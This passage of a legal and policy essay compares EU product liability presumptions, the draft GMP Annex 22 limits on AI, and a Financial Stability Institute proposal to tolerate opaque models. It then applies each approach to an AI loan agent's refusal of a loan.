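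Article 10(4) applies when, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume whichever of these she shows to be likely.

Suppose an AI system controls the boiler in a house, and the boiler catches fire. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the logs, the court presumes that the boiler was defective. The owner still has to prove that the defect caused the damage, but the court presumes this too if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the manufacturer discloses everything and her experts still cannot tell what the system did, she has to show that a defect was likely, perhaps by pointing to similar fires in other houses. The court then presumes the defect, and if she also shows that it probably caused the damage, the court presumes the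 causal link. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

Loss does not fit clearly into either category. Article 9 covers evidence that the manufacturer has, so a manufacturer that never kept logs may have nothing to disclose. The directive partly addresses this by presuming that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement, which can include a legal requirement to be able to keep logs. Where no logging requirement exists, a manufacturer might benefit from recording less.

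Late transposition could also weaken the new rules. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline could not rely on the presumptions directly against a manufacturer. She would have to persuade a judge to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. Purely financial loss or discrimination does not trigger liability by itself, so a refused loan falls outside it. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with similar presumptions for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

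An applicant who suspects discrimination may find older case law more useful. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not understand their employer's pay system. The Court of Justice held that once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to give her any information as one factor pointing to discrimination. EU law also shifts the burden of proof in cases about discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in access to services, so similar reasoning could apply to a loan.

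### Restricting the design

Regulators can also decide in advance which kinds of model are acceptable. One example is PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines. PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectors, consulted on the draft together with the European Commission. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only AI models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). It says that generative AI and large language models "should not be used" in these applications.

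A factory that wants to use a permitted model to reject faulty tablets should first describe the common and rare variations the model will encounter. The model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and the test data should be independent of the training data. During testing, the software should record which features contributed to each rejection, using methods such as SHAP where applicable, and a reviewer should check that those features are relevant. If the model's confidence in a result is very low, the factory should consider having it report "undecided". Before any later change, the factory has to evaluate whether to test the model again.

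These requirements help more with replaying decisions and keeping records than with giving the main reasons for a decision. The bank's small neural network is also static and deterministic, but that doesn't make it easier to explain. The draft calls for the contributing features during testing, but not for every tablet that the factory later rejects. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP value may not show which change would have reversed a result.

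A language model can produce the same text every time it gets the same input if it uses the repeatable arithmetic that Thinking Machines Lab and others have developed, so determinism is not a permanent difference between language models and other models either. The draft would still exclude language models by name.

Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that language models would also struggle with the draft's other controls. A manufacturer usually cannot prove that its test cases were absent from the provider's training data. The provider may change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe the computation behind it, and a high probability for a word does not mean that the statement is true. The first two problems are at least partly due to the provider's refusal to cooperate, since it could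 remove much of the difficulty by opening its training data to an auditor and announcing every change. The problems with explanations and confidence would remain even if the provider cooperated fully.

The final text may not keep the ban. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors are preparing that text, received about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). For a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough (*Good manufacturing practice*). *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors plan to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. Bhandari (2026) still described the annex as a consultation draft in early November,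 in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

### Tolerating opacity under safeguards

Financial supervisors may instead relax the demand for explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervisors should sometimes allow models that nobody can fully explain. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, but the views in it are the authors' own.

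Much of the existing guidance on model risk assumes explainability without mentioning it. Directors have to understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers have to document its theory and assumptions, and independent validators have to judge whether it is conceptually sound. These tasks are difficult when a model has billions of weights. No method for explaining generative AI is generally accepted, and methods such as SHAP can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. Most guidance also does not distinguish between the explanations that a director, a supervisor and a customer need. In a British survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used because the models came from other companies.

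Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also find it somewhat ironic that supervisors require closer scrutiny of riskier models. Opacity tends to raise a model's risk rating, so the guidance emphasizes explanation most where it is hardest to provide. But this is a normal result of risk-based supervision, since a bank has more reason to examine a model closely when it understands the model poorly and uses it for important decisions.

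The paper keeps a role for explanations. For critical uses, supervisors could require models that are explainable by design, or several explanation methods together, and could ask developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one. The more controversial proposal is a waiver for complex models that fall somewhat short of the standard but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The waiver would depend on the risk of the use and require safeguards such as frequent tests of whether results stay stable, continuous monitoring, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers. For uses that could greatly affect customers or the bank's soundness, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

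For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest limiting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement. The international Basel III standards set it at 72.5% of the result from the standard method. If that method gives €100 million of risk-weighted assets and the bank's model gives €50 million, the bank has to use €72.5 million. A 90% floor would raise that to €90 million, so an unnoticed error in the model could do less damage.

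### The case against tolerance

Lenders may find it hard to meet the condition that a complex model must be significantly better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute believe complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. In the comparisons of readable models, the best were about as accurate as complex models on many tabular datasets. The waiver would therefore matter mainly for systems that read free text, such as the loan agent.

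Good performance figures can also hide errors against the people a bank refuses. The bank learns whether approved customers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejected reliable foreign applicants could therefore still have an excellent repayment record. Stability tests would not reveal the discrimination either, because a model can discriminate consistently. To detect it, the bank would need to change the nationality on test applications and rerun the model, which is a way of investigating the reasons for its decisions.

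Human oversight is a weak substitute if it means approving one result at a time, because the reviewer may not notice what is wrong with the model. Bhandari describes a medicine manufacturer whose AI tool classified incidents by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. Only a review of several months of results showed that the tool always rated incidents at one site as low or medium risk. That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave low ratings when it did not find words such as "sterile". The example supports the paper's call for continuous monitoring.

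The proposal also leaves unclear whether a waiver would cover a provider that refuses to explain its model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list providers' reluctance to explain proprietary models among the difficulties of complying with current guidance. If a waiver covered that reluctance, providers would have less reason to disclose anything, and banks less reason to insist on disclosure. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. Under its guidance, a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Taken literally, that would exclude every large language model. A more workable rule would limit waivers to explanations that the provider could not supply even if it wanted to.

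A supervisor also cannot waive rights that belong to the applicant. A bank with permission to use an opaque model would still have to give the applicant any reasons that the GDPR or Regulation B requires. Allowing an opaque model is easier to defend when it forecasts a bank's total losses, because the actual losses eventually become known and no individual needs a reason.

### The refused loan under each response

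None of these four approaches directly governs a private bank's refusal of a loan. The French decision concerns public authorities, *Ligue des droits humains* concerns passenger screening, the Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss, Annex 22 is about medicines, and the waiver is only a proposal. But legislators could extend any of these approaches to lending.

Suppose the loan agent refuses an applicant because of something in its provider's model. In one case, the provider has the model's full reasoning and version history but will not release them. In the other, the provider and the bank disclose everything and rerun the agent hundreds of times, but nobody finds a short statement that correctly predicts when its recommendation changes.

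| Response, if extended to lending | Refusal: the provider withholds the explanation | Inability: nobody can find a short, accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, as in the French decision | The bank may not decide by the agent alone | The bank may not decide by the agent alone if it cannot explain in detail how the agent handled her case |
| Shifted burden, as in the Product Liability Directive | The court presumes a fault if the company she sues has the evidence and fails to disclose it | The court presumes a fault only if she shows that one is likely |
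| Restricted design, as in draft Annex 22 | The bank may not use the agent, or any other model whose documentation it cannot review | The bank may not use the agent, but may use a scorecard or a fixed neural network |
| Tolerance, as in the Financial Stability Institute paper | Unclear, because the paper treats providers' secrecy as one of the difficulties | The bank may keep the agent if it is clearly better than simpler models and the safeguards are in place |

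The burden-shifting rule has a gap when one company makes the decision and another has the evidence. If the applicant sues the bank, the bank can truthfully say that the provider's records are not at its disposal. She would then have to sue the provider as well, or the legislation would have to treat a provider's refusal as the bank's own. The second option would give the bank a strong reason to demand access to the records before signing the contract.

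A presumption works best against a company that refuses to release evidence, because the company can avoid the presumption by releasing it. When nobody has an explanation, the presumption can only determine who pays. The French prohibition covers only decisions that rest solely on an algorithm, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an officer sign each loan refusal.

The French requirement of a fresh decision on appeal would probably help the applicant most in both versions. She could get an answer about her loan without waiting for the provider to change its mind or for researchers to understand its model. If the reviewing officer refused her again, he could give reasons that she could check against her records and the bank's policy, although his account of his motives might be no more reliable than anyone else's.
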